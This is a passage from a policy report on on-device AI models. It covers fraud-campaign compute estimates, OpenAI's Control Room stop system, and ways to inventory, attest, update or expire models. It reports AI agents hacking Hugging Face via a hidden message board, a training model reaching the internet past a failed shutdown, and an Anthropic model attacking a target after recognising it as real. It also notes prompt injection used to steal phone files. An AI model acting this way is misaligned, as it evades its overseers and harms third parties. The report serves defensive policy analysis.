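| Phone fraud | Scam calls that imitate a relative's voice | One spoken reply in a live call | 1 to 2 seconds |

Puri broke each campaign into steps, such as writing an email or turning text into speech, and measured the calculations and memory traffic for each step on an Nvidia V100, an older data-centre chip. Puri then ran the simulation many times with different model sizes, message lengths and deadlines, and multiplied the upper estimates by ten to allow for work the simulation left out, such as researching victims online.

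A single V100 or Apple's M2 Ultra desktop chip could cover most of the resulting range. Ten V100s, which Puri says cost only thousands of dollars on eBay, would exceed the upper estimates for all four attacks.

The formulas for model speed give a similar answer for the text campaigns. The largest political campaign has 100,000 posts of 100 tokens each, or 10 million tokens. A phone running a 4-billion-parameter model at 30 tokens per second could write them in less than four days. The largest email campaign, 25,000 emails of 500 tokens each, would take just under five days. If the criminal needed ten times as much text, two phones could produce it within a month. These times assume that the phones run nonstop at their theoretical maximum speed, but with slower phones the job would only take longer or need a few more devices.

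The simulation measures computing but doesn't test whether the campaigns would succeed, and Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully proved that models of this size can carry them out. In the studies Puri cites, people identified fake faces and synthetic voices from small models only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The evidence on phishing emails is weaker because it comes from Claude 3.5, which runs on Anthropic's servers. Puri notes that several open models with fewer than 32 billion parameters have since overtaken Claude 3.5 in a popular ranking based on users' votes, but a model that users prefer to chat with won't necessarily be better at fraud.

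Computing was also not the main obstacle in the real cases. The Ubiquiti fraud happened in 2015, before criminals had useful language models. The simulation starts with the attacker already in control of the company email accounts, and it leaves out the work of creating 13,000 social media accounts. A small model makes the writing easier but doesn't give the attacker any of these accounts.

Puri argues that governments can't prevent such campaigns by limiting access to chips, because ordinary commercial and academic work needs more computing than any of the campaigns do. That comparison is doubtful for the two smallest examples of ordinary work. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so even the smallest political campaign, using a 2-billion-parameter model, would need about 10,000 trillion operations. Puri's estimates for a day of call-centre transcription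 and a day of email screening are between 10 and 1,000 trillion. The conclusion still holds, because any limit strict enough to stop a campaign that can run on one phone would also stop people from using phones.

The results are a good reason to worry about small models, but not about how many of them there are, because a criminal who can run the whole campaign on one laptop gains nothing from a billion copies on other devices, whether or not those copies are patched.

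### Which harms need a frontier model, and which need many devices

Breaking into well-defended organisations still seems to require a frontier model or something close to it. In the July incident, OpenAI's agents found and combined previously unknown flaws, and no published test of a small model has shown comparable ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicts that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon be as capable. The first of these will probably be very large. Kimi K3, the open-weight model that Axios described as approaching US frontier performance, is a more realistic tool for a skilled attacker than any model that runs on a phone. Attackers can run such a model on rented servers, where its developer has no control over it.

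Some attacks need only basic skills, even when a frontier model carries them out. Anthropic found that three of its models had broken into real organisations during tests, using simple methods such as exploiting weak passwords. The Mirai malware also exploited weak passwords in 2016, using a list of 62 and no AI.

Large numbers of devices matter most when an attacker wants their internet connections, as in a DDoS attack or a proxy network. They also matter when one flaw exposes the private data of everyone with the same phone assistant, or when malware needs many places to survive. A model's skill is less important for exploiting connections or stealing data. For example, an attacker could steal files from millions of phones by hiding instructions in a popular web page, if the assistant can open files and send data.

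### Stopping a model in 35 seconds

In November 2026, OpenAI announced that it could stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of deciding to. It uses a central system that, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*, is connected to every job that runs a model on its research infrastructure.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) ("OpenAI deploys 'Control Room' control system") describes how the system stops a job. When a monitor detects a problem, it sends the job's ID to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and rejects the request. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software briefly stores recent permissions instead of checking every request afresh. OpenAI is trying to remove the delay.

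If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, frontier research jobs get no more output until it works again. Most devices, by contrast, keep running their models after the maker's servers shut down.

The median delay before Linux fixes reached Google's Pixel phones was 181 days, about 450,000 times as long as 35 seconds. That ratio exaggerates the difference, because stopping a model is much easier than correcting it. OpenAI took about 24 hours to restore the previous version of GPT-4o, so comparing corrections gives a ratio of about 180. Google could probably replace a faulty model in Chrome faster than it fixes a phone's kernel, but not on computers that are switched off or no longer get updates.

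Control Room also covers only OpenAI's research. The company has separate ways to take down its public models, according to 凤凰网.

The 35 seconds also don't include the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do. On 20 September 2026, a model in training used a gap in OpenAI's network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that an automatic shutdown system had failed. The episode shows that a provider with full access to its own servers can take hours to stop a model, though it isn't evidence that Control Room is slow, because OpenAI announced that system several weeks later.

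### When central control fails

A company that can update millions of computers at once can also break them all with one faulty update. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent Windows computers a file meant to help its software gather data on new attack methods, according to the company's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). CrowdStrike's checks had missed an error in the file. The error made the software try to read memory that it had no permission to use, which crashed the computer (SiliconANGLE, 2024).

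CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes after releasing it. By then, it had affected 8.5 million computers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage*. That is an average of about 109,000 a minute, whereas Mirai took 20 hours to infect 64,500 devices. Withdrawing the file didn't repair computers that had already crashed, and staff had to fix many by hand. Airlines, banks and hospitals were still having problems when CrowdStrike published its review five days later.

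Attackers can abuse the same kind of access. In 2020, Russian intelligence officers added a backdoor to Orion, a network-management program made by the American company SolarWinds. SolarWinds then signed the altered program and distributed it as a normal update. Up to 18,000 customers installed it, and the attackers then broke into about 100 companies and nine US government agencies. Customers who had ignored security experts' advice to install updates were safe from this attack. An attacker who took over the update system for a phone maker's AI model could reach far more devices.

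Frontier developers have also lost track of what their own models were doing. OpenAI's agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer. OpenAI did not connect the breach to its own agents until 20 July. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and that 700 of them had joined the attack.

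OpenAI could have found out earlier. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents using the message board and the internet, but the managers who handled a related security problem in early July didn't realise what was happening. Central logs are useful only if the right people read and understand them.

After OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of these runs, Anthropic's models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations. The earliest run dated from April, three months before the review. Two of the organisations hadn't noticed anything, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third.

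The causes differed from those at OpenAI. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the connection open. One older model kept attacking after it recognised that its target was real, while the newest one stopped. In both companies' tests, the models ran without some of the safeguards that protect public versions. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* notes that open models have escaped from test environments too.

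These failures weaken the case for relying on central control, but they don't make the two situations equal. Once OpenAI and Anthropic understood what had happened, they could stop the tests, and OpenAI locked away the weights of the model most responsible. The owner of an infected TV box can't do anything comparable and usually has no logs to search.

### Whether small models are a secondary risk

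People who see small models as a secondary risk can argue that the models are too weak, the hardware is too slow and defenders have better tools. The evidence for the first two points is currently strong. In Anthropic's worm experiments, the small models couldn't direct the spread and the TV boxes were very slow. Better phones and laptops avoid much of the speed problem, but they are also the most likely to get updates.

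Defenders also have access to better models. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organisations early use of its strongest models for finding and fixing software flaws, according to The Next Web. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) reported that Hugging Face used an open Chinese model on its own servers in responding to the July attack. However, better models mainly speed up finding flaws and writing fixes, and a device still goes without a fix if its maker doesn't send one out or has closed.

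The opposing argument is that small models will soon catch up, and old copies that nobody can patch will remain in use. The risk depends heavily on how soon they catch up. Suppose defenders publish fixes on the day a frontier model learns to exploit a set of flaws. The fixes take 181 days to reach the update system, and 10% of devices never install them. Among the rest, the number still unpatched then halves every 30 days. If small models gain the same skill after six months, about 96% of devices are still vulnerable. If they take 18 months, about 10% are, and almost all of those will never get the fixes.

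Small models could plausibly catch up after either delay. If the delay is the longer one, managed devices are reasonably safe and the problem is mostly abandoned devices, but if it is the shorter one, even well-supported phones are at risk. The calculation understates the risk by assuming that defenders find every flaw immediately, but overstates it by applying the slow Pixel figures to all flaws, including those that vendors treat as emergencies.

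A copy of a model doesn't become more capable with age, so the Gemini Nano on a forgotten laptop will be no better at hacking in 2030 than it is now. But its flaws become more dangerous, because attackers keep finding new ways to exploit a model that never changes. Old hardware can also become more useful to attackers, who can replace the existing model with a newer one of the same size.

Defenders can sometimes protect the targets of an attack even when they can't patch the devices used to carry it out. A bank can improve its checks on payments whether a fraudster's email came from a laptop or a data centre. This works less well when defence is slow. In a post on open-weight models, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. He argues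 that developers should test for this before release instead of assuming that broad access favours either side.

On balance, small on-device models now pose less risk than frontier models for harms that depend on skill. They already matter for harms that depend on producing a lot of text at low cost, and devices that no longer get updates are a risk even without a model. The comparison could change during the lifetime of devices now on sale, since people often keep a TV box or phone for longer than small models may take to catch up with today's frontier models.

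### Which catastrophes have a worked-out path

CrowdStrike has already caused a large outage by accident, and Mirai's operators caused one on purpose. Criminals or a hostile government could cause a longer one by hijacking an update system and using it to install malware that can destroy firmware, as VPNFilter could. Both steps have happened separately, but not on hundreds of millions of devices.

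It is also clear how small models could be used for mass fraud. The computing is cheap and the methods are old, so the main uncertainty is how many more people would fall for it. Total losses could be enormous without any single incident being a disaster.

No AI model is yet both small enough to run on household devices and able to spread by itself as a worm. If one appears, the next question will be what else it can do.

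It seems less plausible that a frontier model could escape its developer and hide on household devices. One copy of a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, about 1,500 GB, would fill the memory of at least 375 TV boxes with 4 GB each, and the boxes would have to exchange data over home internet connections to generate every token. Stolen space on powerful servers would be a much better hiding place. In Anthropic's three incidents, no model copied itself out or deliberately tried to escape.

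Nobody has shown how billions of small models could together act as a superintelligence. The copies have no common goal or means of coordinating.

The lack of a small model with the necessary skill limits the risk from biological weapons. Puri points out that designing a pathogen might take little computing, but producing one requires a laboratory. If a small model with that skill became available, one copy held by a malicious user would be enough to create the risk, even if every other device in the world were updated.

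## Technical ways to find, update, isolate or disable models

When a vendor learns of a dangerous flaw in an on-device model, it has to find out which devices hold the model, send them a corrected version, and isolate or disable the copies it can't correct. Most of the tools for this have to be in place before the flaw is discovered. For example, a camera without a protected key can't prove which model it is running, and a vendor can't disable a model by withdrawing its decryption key if the developer published the model unencrypted.

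### Inventories of models and components

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the parts in a product. For a product with an AI model, it can include the model's name and version, the base model it was built from and the software that runs it. It can also include the model file's hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so a company can use it to identify a model's exact version.

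If researchers find a backdoor in a popular base model, companies with good inventories can quickly list the products that contain it, without needing special hardware in the devices. In May 2026 the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies agreed on the minimum information that an inventory for AI should contain. ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the French agency's announcement, lists faster responses to vulnerabilities among the benefits. The agreed minimum includes hashes, according to SecurityWeek, but Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) notes that it is voluntary.

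Public information about models is often too thin to fill in such a list. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, used an automated tool to create inventories for 97,940 models from their Hugging Face pages. The inventories scored an average of 54.3 out of 100 for completeness. A low score doesn't mean that a company couldn't find the model, because the score also counts details that nobody needs in an emergency, such as environmental impact. Every inventory had the model's name and version, but just 211 contained an informative description. Only 39% named a dataset, so about three fifths wouldn't help someone trace poisoned training data.

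An inventory covers what the vendor shipped, so it misses any open-weight model the owner installed later. It may not match the shipped product either. Tzoumas (2026) warns in *Edge AI Software Supply Chain Visibility* that compressing a model for a device produces a different file from the one inspectors reviewed.

### Signed model files

Developers can sign model files the same way vendors sign updates. NVIDIA signs the models in its online catalogue, but according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), checking the signatures when a server downloads a model is still a manual step.

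A developer's signature doesn't cover quantized versions of a model. Liu and Tsai (2026) explain in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that the developer signs the original weights, but people usually run a smaller version that somebody else has made. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that every round of fine-tuning or quantization requires a new signature. Whoever made the smaller version can sign it, but that signature shows only where the file came from, so a dishonest publisher can sign a backdoored version.

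A stricter check is to repeat the quantization from the signed original and see whether the result has the same hash. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded Hugging Face pages that offer models in GGUF, the file format for llama.cpp. None included everything needed to repeat the quantization, partly because GGUF has no field for the conversion software's settings. For four pages that gave more detail than most, the researchers couldn't reproduce any of the Q4_K_M files from the published information alone. After they supplied two missing settings, they reproduced seven of eight quantized files exactly on PC processors.

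The gap looks fixable, because one software setting made the results identical on all the platforms tested and increased a standard measure of the model's prediction error by only 0.06%. However, llama.cpp doesn't use that setting by default, and an exact match wouldn't reveal a backdoor in the signed original.

### Scanning the internet

A scan can find models whose owners have left them open to the internet, even if nobody kept an inventory. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) searched for Ollama servers every day for a year, ending in February 2026. They found 152,137 addresses over the year but only about 16,000 on the last day. An open Ollama server reports its version number on request, so the researchers could see which servers lacked each of five security fixes.

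Very few owners installed the fixes. Depending on the flaw, 0.43% to 2.90% of the addresses with an old version had a fixed version by the end of the study, while 30% to 65% had disappeared. Between 882 and 1,796 new addresses appeared with versions older than the fix. The true patching rate may be higher, because a server that moved to a new address before its owner updated it would count as having disappeared.

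The share of servers with a flaw that lets strangers bypass the login fell from 61% to 41% in two months, mainly because old servers went offline and new ones started with newer software. From the totals alone, the drop would have looked like rapid patching.

Scans can also find signs of misuse. SentinelLABS identified at least 201 hosts with standard instructions that removed the model's safety restrictions. But scans can miss open servers as well as the models built into phones and browsers. Xu and colleagues checked only Ollama's usual port (a numbered entry point for network traffic), while an older Censys scan found more than a quarter of open Ollama servers on other ports.

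### Remote attestation step by step

Remote attestation lets a device prove what software it is running to a computer elsewhere. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, describe the general design, which an AI vendor could use as follows:

1. The chip maker puts a secret key in a protected part of the device's hardware and vouches for the matching public key.
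2. When the device starts, code in its permanent memory calculates the hash of the next program before running it. That program does the same for the one after it, and the chain can continue to the software that runs the model and to the weights themselves.
3. A checking server, called the verifier, sends the device a random number. The protected hardware signs the hashes together with this number, so malware can't get away with resending an old report.
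4. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hashes with a list of approved versions.
5. Another system acts on the result. A company network might admit the device, for example, or a vendor might send it the key to an encrypted model.

In an emergency, a vendor that receives such reports can count the devices that still have the flawed version. Each device needs a protected key and a trustworthy first program, which a vendor can't add to a cheap camera after selling it. Oesch and colleagues warn that a hash reported by an ordinary app proves little, because malware can report the expected value. Researchers have broken some protected hardware by manipulating the processor's power controls.

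Attestation shows a device's state at one moment, so it doesn't prove that the approved model produced a later answer. In *VECODI*, Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2026) tested a method that attaches a proof to each result, showing which code and model produced it. On a small Arm development board, this added 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07%, to a run of about 1.2 seconds. Such chips are far too small to run a language model, but the test shows that the proof itself can add little time.

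The verifier's list of approved versions can also be wrong. If a manufacturer builds a backdoor into its firmware, as Videostrong did with its TV boxes, its list will include the backdoored version. For this problem, Oesch and colleagues suggest canary inputs, which are test questions with known answers that the vendor periodically sends to devices. These can reveal a changed model only if they trigger the harmful behaviour and the device doesn't recognise them as a test.

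Attestation also gives companies power over device owners. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a bank that refuses to deal with a device it can't verify. If volunteers repair an abandoned phone's software, its hashes will change and the phone may fail the bank's check, while an unrepaired phone with known flaws might still pass. Owners would be better protected if verifiers also accepted repairs by trusted third parties, but somebody would have to decide which third parties to trust.

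### Staged releases and a spare copy

Once a vendor has found the affected devices and corrected the model, it can send the update to a few devices first, which limits the damage if the update is faulty. CrowdStrike's faulty file reached 8.5 million computers in 78 minutes. If only 1% of them had received it in that time, about 85,000 would have crashed. CrowdStrike said afterwards that it would release such files in stages.

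Releasing a fix in stages leaves devices exposed for longer. In the earlier example of a fix for one billion devices, suppose the vendor sends the fix to 1% of them at first, to 10% after one day and to all of them after three days. The devices that eventually install it would get it 2.8 days later on average. That would add about 2.5 billion device-days of exposure to the original 39 billion, an increase of 6%. Accepting this much extra exposure is usually reasonable to avoid a worldwide outage.

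The vendor must also be able to tell that something has gone wrong. Devices can easily report crashes automatically, but a model that starts flattering people or giving dangerous advice doesn't crash, and the vendor normally can't read conversations that stay on the device. To detect such changes, the vendor would need volunteers who share their conversations, or test devices that run the same questions before and after the update.

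Keeping two copies of the operating system protects against updates that stop a device from working. Many Android phones run one copy while they install the update in the other. The phone then restarts from the new copy and, if that fails several times, automatically goes back to the old one. The same method would work for a model, but two copies of a 4 GB model need 8 GB of storage, which a cheap device may not have. The device also has to detect the failure before it can switch back automatically.

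Malware sometimes prevents a device from restarting, which stops updates from taking effect. Birkholz and colleagues describe a timer in protected hardware that forces a restart unless it regularly receives fresh confirmation that the device is healthy. The owner would need a way to turn the timer off if the maker went out of business, because a device that no longer received confirmations would keep restarting.

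### Refusing old versions and the Raspberry Pi study

A valid signature doesn't show that an update is new. An attacker can save an old, flawed version that the vendor once signed and send it to the device later. To prevent this, each update carries a version number, and the device refuses any update whose number isn't higher than the last one it accepted. This rule can also block the automatic return to an older spare copy, so the device should raise its minimum version only after the new copy has worked for a while.

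Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, tested such checks on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small computer, with 16 GB of memory. They cut its software off from the network and ran 4-bit Qwen2.5 models that answered questions from 950 stored passages. The updates they tested were new collections of documents with a search index, which they call knowledge packs, and didn't change the models' weights.

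They compared a basic check of the signature and hashes with a fuller one that also covered the version number, expiry date, signing key and compatibility:

| Update sent to the device | Basic check | Fuller check |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine new version | Accepted | Accepted |
| Older version | Accepted | Rejected |
| Current version sent again | Accepted | Rejected |
| Expired version | Accepted | Rejected |
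| Version for a different search model | Accepted | Rejected |
| Version signed with a cancelled key | Accepted | Rejected |
| The same, but naming the current key | Accepted | Rejected |
| Unknown signer, altered text or wrong index (three attacks) | Rejected | Rejected |
| Properly signed version with false content | Accepted | Accepted |

The basic check let through six of the nine attacks on the update process, and the fuller check stopped all nine. The fuller check took almost no extra time, with a median of 4.55 milliseconds compared with 4.53 for the basic check. The researchers' first version of the fuller check wrongly accepted an update that was signed with a cancelled key but named the current one. They found the mistake during a review and repeated the tests.

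Checking a finished pack also took far less time than building one on the device, where processing the passages for the search index took 28.8 minutes, so it makes sense for the publisher to build and sign the update elsewhere. A 4 GB model would take longer to check than these small packs because the device has to read the whole file. Reading it at 400 MB per second would take about ten seconds, which is still practical.

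The last row of the table shows the main weakness. The researchers chose 30 questions that the 3-billion-parameter model had answered correctly, then added 150 false passages to the collection and signed it with the proper key. The model then answered none of them correctly. It gave the planted answer to 14, declined to answer 15 and gave a different wrong answer to one. A filter that blocks questions unrelated to the stored passages didn't help, because the false passages closely matched the questions. A check that the passages supported the answer didn't stop any of the 14 planted answers, because the false passages did support them.

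Even without an attack, the models made many mistakes. The 3- and 7-billion-parameter models each answered 75 of 100 answerable questions correctly, with median times of 22 and 50 seconds, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model answered 27 correctly. The study used one device and one set of questions. Both researchers work for a company that develops software in this area, though they released their code and data. The version checks should work in much the same way for model weights, but false content would be harder to find because people can't read weights as they can a document.

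### Smaller corrections

Adapters and new filter rules are easier to send than a whole model. Sending a 20 MB adapter to 100 million computers would transfer 2 million GB, compared with 400 million GB for a 4 GB model. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis note that the vendor can also withdraw one faulty adapter without replacing everything else.

However, the original weights remain on the device, so anyone who controls it can remove the adapter and restore the flawed model. A device that has missed earlier updates may also lack the version of the model that the adapter needs.

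### Blocking devices on the network

If a device can't get an update, its internet provider may still be able to stop attackers from reaching it. The provider can block traffic to a particular port, filter known malicious traffic or disconnect the customer. These measures don't require any change to the device, so they work even if its maker has gone out of business. Internet providers probably helped reduce Mirai infections in several countries this way.

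A few companies could do a lot to secure open Ollama servers. Xu and colleagues found that ten cloud and hosting companies accounted for 46.7% of their daily observations, and the top five for about a third. These companies could warn their customers or keep Ollama's port closed unless a customer asks to open it. Changing the standard instructions for running Ollama in Docker would also help, because they currently open the server to other computers.

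Home computers are harder to reach. A cloud company can shut down a customer's rented server, but SentinelLABS notes that there is often no comparable control over a machine in a home. SentinelLABS found that 56% of its hosts were on a type of network that includes home internet providers. The two studies' results differ partly because SentinelLABS counted each host once, while Xu and colleagues gave more weight to servers that stayed online for many days.

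An internet provider usually sees only the household's shared address, so disconnecting one infected TV box may cut off the whole family. Blocking a port is less drastic, but the owner can move the server to another port. Neither measure stops the model from running. The password thief with a model on a laptop doesn't need incoming connections, so blocking a port wouldn't help in that case.

On their own networks, companies can give full access only to devices that pass attestation and put the others on a restricted network where they can still download updates.

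### Cutting off tools and accounts

A flawed assistant is less dangerous if it can't send emails, spend money or control equipment. Microsoft recommends putting a separate program between the model and its tools. The model proposes an action, and the program checks it against fixed rules before releasing the password or other credential that the action requires. The rules can limit which tools the model uses, how often it uses them and what it does with them.

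In an emergency, the vendor could change the rules on what the assistant may do, to block outgoing emails while still letting it summarise text. This works only if the device receives the new rules. Permitted actions can also be harmful, so Microsoft advises separate approval for actions with serious consequences.

Online services can cut off a model's access to them without updating the device it runs on. For example, if an assistant uses someone's email account, the email company can cancel the assistant's access from its own servers. Cancelling access is therefore one of the few measures that work well for abandoned devices, but it doesn't protect files stored on a device or equipment connected directly to it.

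### Model weights that expire

A vendor can also design a model to work only with the vendor's continued permission. *Amulet* (2025) describes a system in which a device must pass remote attestation before it downloads the encrypted weights and decrypts them inside protected hardware, using a key from the attestation process. Microsoft recommends treating such permission as a renewable lease that ends when the device can no longer show that it is in an approved state. To disable a flawed model, the vendor stops renewing the lease.

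The design determines whether the vendor can withdraw permission later. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (Vandenberghe, 2026) encrypts a model with a key stored in the device's fuses, tiny parts of the chip that can't be reset. A copy of the encrypted file is useless on another device, and running the model takes only 6% longer. But because the key is permanent, this protects against copying without by itself making the model expire.

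Kiri and colleagues limit the number of times a device can use its model. The provider issues a signed permission, and the device refuses further requests once it has used up its allowance. A limit on uses could avoid a weakness of expiry dates, which depend on the device's clock, as Feretzakis and Papaspyridis point out. If someone can set the clock back, an expired model may start working again.

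None of these research prototypes and design recommendations demonstrates expiry on millions of consumer devices. They also protect only models that the developer has kept encrypted. Someone who downloads open weights can copy them to any computer with enough memory and run them with software that doesn't check for a lease. Even when a model is encrypted, a single successful theft can defeat this protection. Oesch and colleagues note that cancelling a device's keys stops future updates but can't bring back weights that someone has already extracted.

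### The dilemma of expiry

An ordinary command to switch off a model works only if it reaches the device. Malware can block the command, and a device in a drawer never receives it. Expiry doesn't need a command, because the model stops when the device receives no messages. But the model also stops on healthy devices that are offline for a good reason, such as those on ships or in disaster areas.

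Suppose 100 million devices have the same model, and each renews its lease every day that it is online. Assume that 5% of them will at some point be offline for more than a week, 1% for more than 30 days and 0.1% for more than 180 days. The choice of lease then has these effects:

| Length of lease | How long a flawed copy can keep running offline | Healthy devices that lose the model |
|---|---|---|
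| 7 days | 7 days | 5 million |
| 30 days | 30 days | 1 million |
| 180 days | 180 days | 100,000 |
| No expiry | No limit | None |

The percentages are illustrative, but no lease length removes both problems. The right length also depends on what the device does. Losing a writing assistant for a week is a nuisance, but Oesch and colleagues warn that interrupting a heart monitor can be as harmful as an attack. They recommend deciding in advance what a device may keep doing when nobody can verify it.

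One compromise is to let different functions expire at different times. A phone assistant could lose its access to email and payments after a week offline but keep translating text for a year. A medical device could continue its basic measurements and warn its user that the AI analysis is out of date. This would reduce the harm from expiry, although any flaw in the model could still affect the functions that keep working.

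The dilemma is worst when the vendor closes. If the leases run out, every customer loses a product that may have worked perfectly. If the vendor first sends out a permanent key, the products keep working, but nobody will fix any flaws in them. A successor company could take over the leases, but only if someone pays for the servers and for new security fixes.

### Who controls the off switch

A system that can disable every copy of a model is a target for attackers. An attacker who steals the key for stop commands could switch off millions of devices at once, and one who shuts down the lease server could do the same more slowly. Oesch and colleagues describe how hackers got into 150,000 of the security company Verkada's live cameras in 2021 because the company had neglected basic protections. An attacker can also set off alarms that erase a device's keys when they detect tampering.

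The rightful owner of the switch can misuse it too. A company could disable a working model to sell a newer one, or a government could order the company to cut off a group of users. The order that led Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 shows that governments are willing to intervene in this way. Expiring weights would extend that power to models on people's own devices.

Vendors can reduce these risks by dividing control of the stop command. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis cite The Update Framework, a design for secure updates that gives different signing tasks to different keys. A stop command could similarly require signatures from two or more organisations. This would make theft and abuse harder but might delay the response to a real emergency. Vendors could also limit the command to dangerous functions, so that a stolen key couldn't disable the whole device.

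### Which mechanisms suit which devices

The table applies to models that came with the device. An open-weight model that the owner added belongs in the column for unmanaged devices, even if the phone or laptop it runs on gets regular updates.

| Mechanism | Managed devices | Unmanaged devices | Abandoned devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Shows which products contain the model | Misses models that owners add | Helps only if someone kept the list |
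| Signed model files | The device can check them automatically | The owner usually has to check | Old signatures still work, but nobody signs fixes |
| Internet scan | Seldom needed | Finds models open to the internet | Finds devices open to the internet |
| Remote attestation | Works with suitable hardware | Usually nobody asks for a report | Nobody keeps the list of approved versions current |
| Staged updates and a spare copy | Work well for failures the device can detect | Help only if the owner installs the update | No updates to install |
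| Refusal of old versions | Keeps flawed versions from returning | The owner can often reinstall an old file | Protects the last version, including its flaws |
| Adapters and new filters | Quick to deliver | The owner can decline or remove them | Nobody makes them |
| Blocking by internet providers | Useful until a fix arrives | Possible, but may affect the whole household | Often the best remaining option |
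| Cutting off online accounts | Works | Works | Works if the online service still operates |
| Expiring weights | Work if the vendor built them in | Don't work for open weights | Stop the flawed model but also its useful functions |

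## Laws on support, updates and recall

Many vendors will keep updating old devices only if a law requires it. AI laws mostly put duties on model developers, often according to how much computing power they used for training. Product laws apply to whoever sells the device or the software, and they matter more for small models in households, although they were written for ordinary software.

### Why compute thresholds miss small models

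Engineers estimate the computing needed to train a language model with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The result is a count of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. For each token of text, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to change the weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, the calculation includes only the parameters used for each token.

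The EU sets two thresholds for training compute. A model that can generate text, speech, images or video normally counts as "general-purpose" if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Above 10^25 FLOP, it may count as posing "systemic risk", which brings further duties, as CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* explains. California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same compute threshold.

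The table applies the formula to models trained on 20 trillion tokens, a large but realistic amount.

| Parameters | Training compute | Thresholds passed |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 8.4 × 10^21 FLOP | None |
| 2 billion | 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP | EU general-purpose |
| 4 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | EU general-purpose |
| 30 billion | 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP | EU general-purpose |
| 1 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | All of them |

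To reach 10^25 FLOP, the developer of the 4-billion-parameter model would have to train it on about 417 trillion tokens, roughly 21 times as many. Small models will therefore almost always stay below the stricter thresholds, however capable they become. Training compute indicates ability fairly well when developers train large models from scratch, but less well when they train a small model on a large one's outputs, or when the size needed for a given ability falls tenfold in a year.

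Lowering the training-compute thresholds wouldn't help much. To cover the 4-billion-parameter example, the EU would have to cut its systemic-risk threshold about 20-fold, and California would have to cut its own about 200-fold. Puri's objection that limits on chips would disrupt ordinary work also applies to lower thresholds. A lower threshold would still be based on training compute, which doesn't determine how many devices hold a model or whether anyone can update them.

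The EU can partly get around this because the Commission can classify a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds, including its number of users. It could in principle use that power for a small model built into a popular browser.

### What the EU AI Act still requires

The EU amended its AI Act in July 2026, and the changes took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. A developer who uses more than 10^23 FLOP to train a small model must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence can be exempt from the first two duties. None of the four duties requires a developer to fix the model or support it for any length of time.

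The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. The Commission can ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but for an open-weight model, that would affect only the official file.

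People who modify a model mostly don't take on the developer's duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 4-billion-parameter example, that threshold is 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Fine-tuning the model on a million tokens of examples to remove its refusals would take about 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP, nearly seven million times less.

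Providers of "high-risk" AI systems have stricter duties and must correct, disable, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules. The Act's definition of recall includes disabling a system as well as returning it, which suits software. But the amendment delayed most of these requirements. According to Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, they apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety law.

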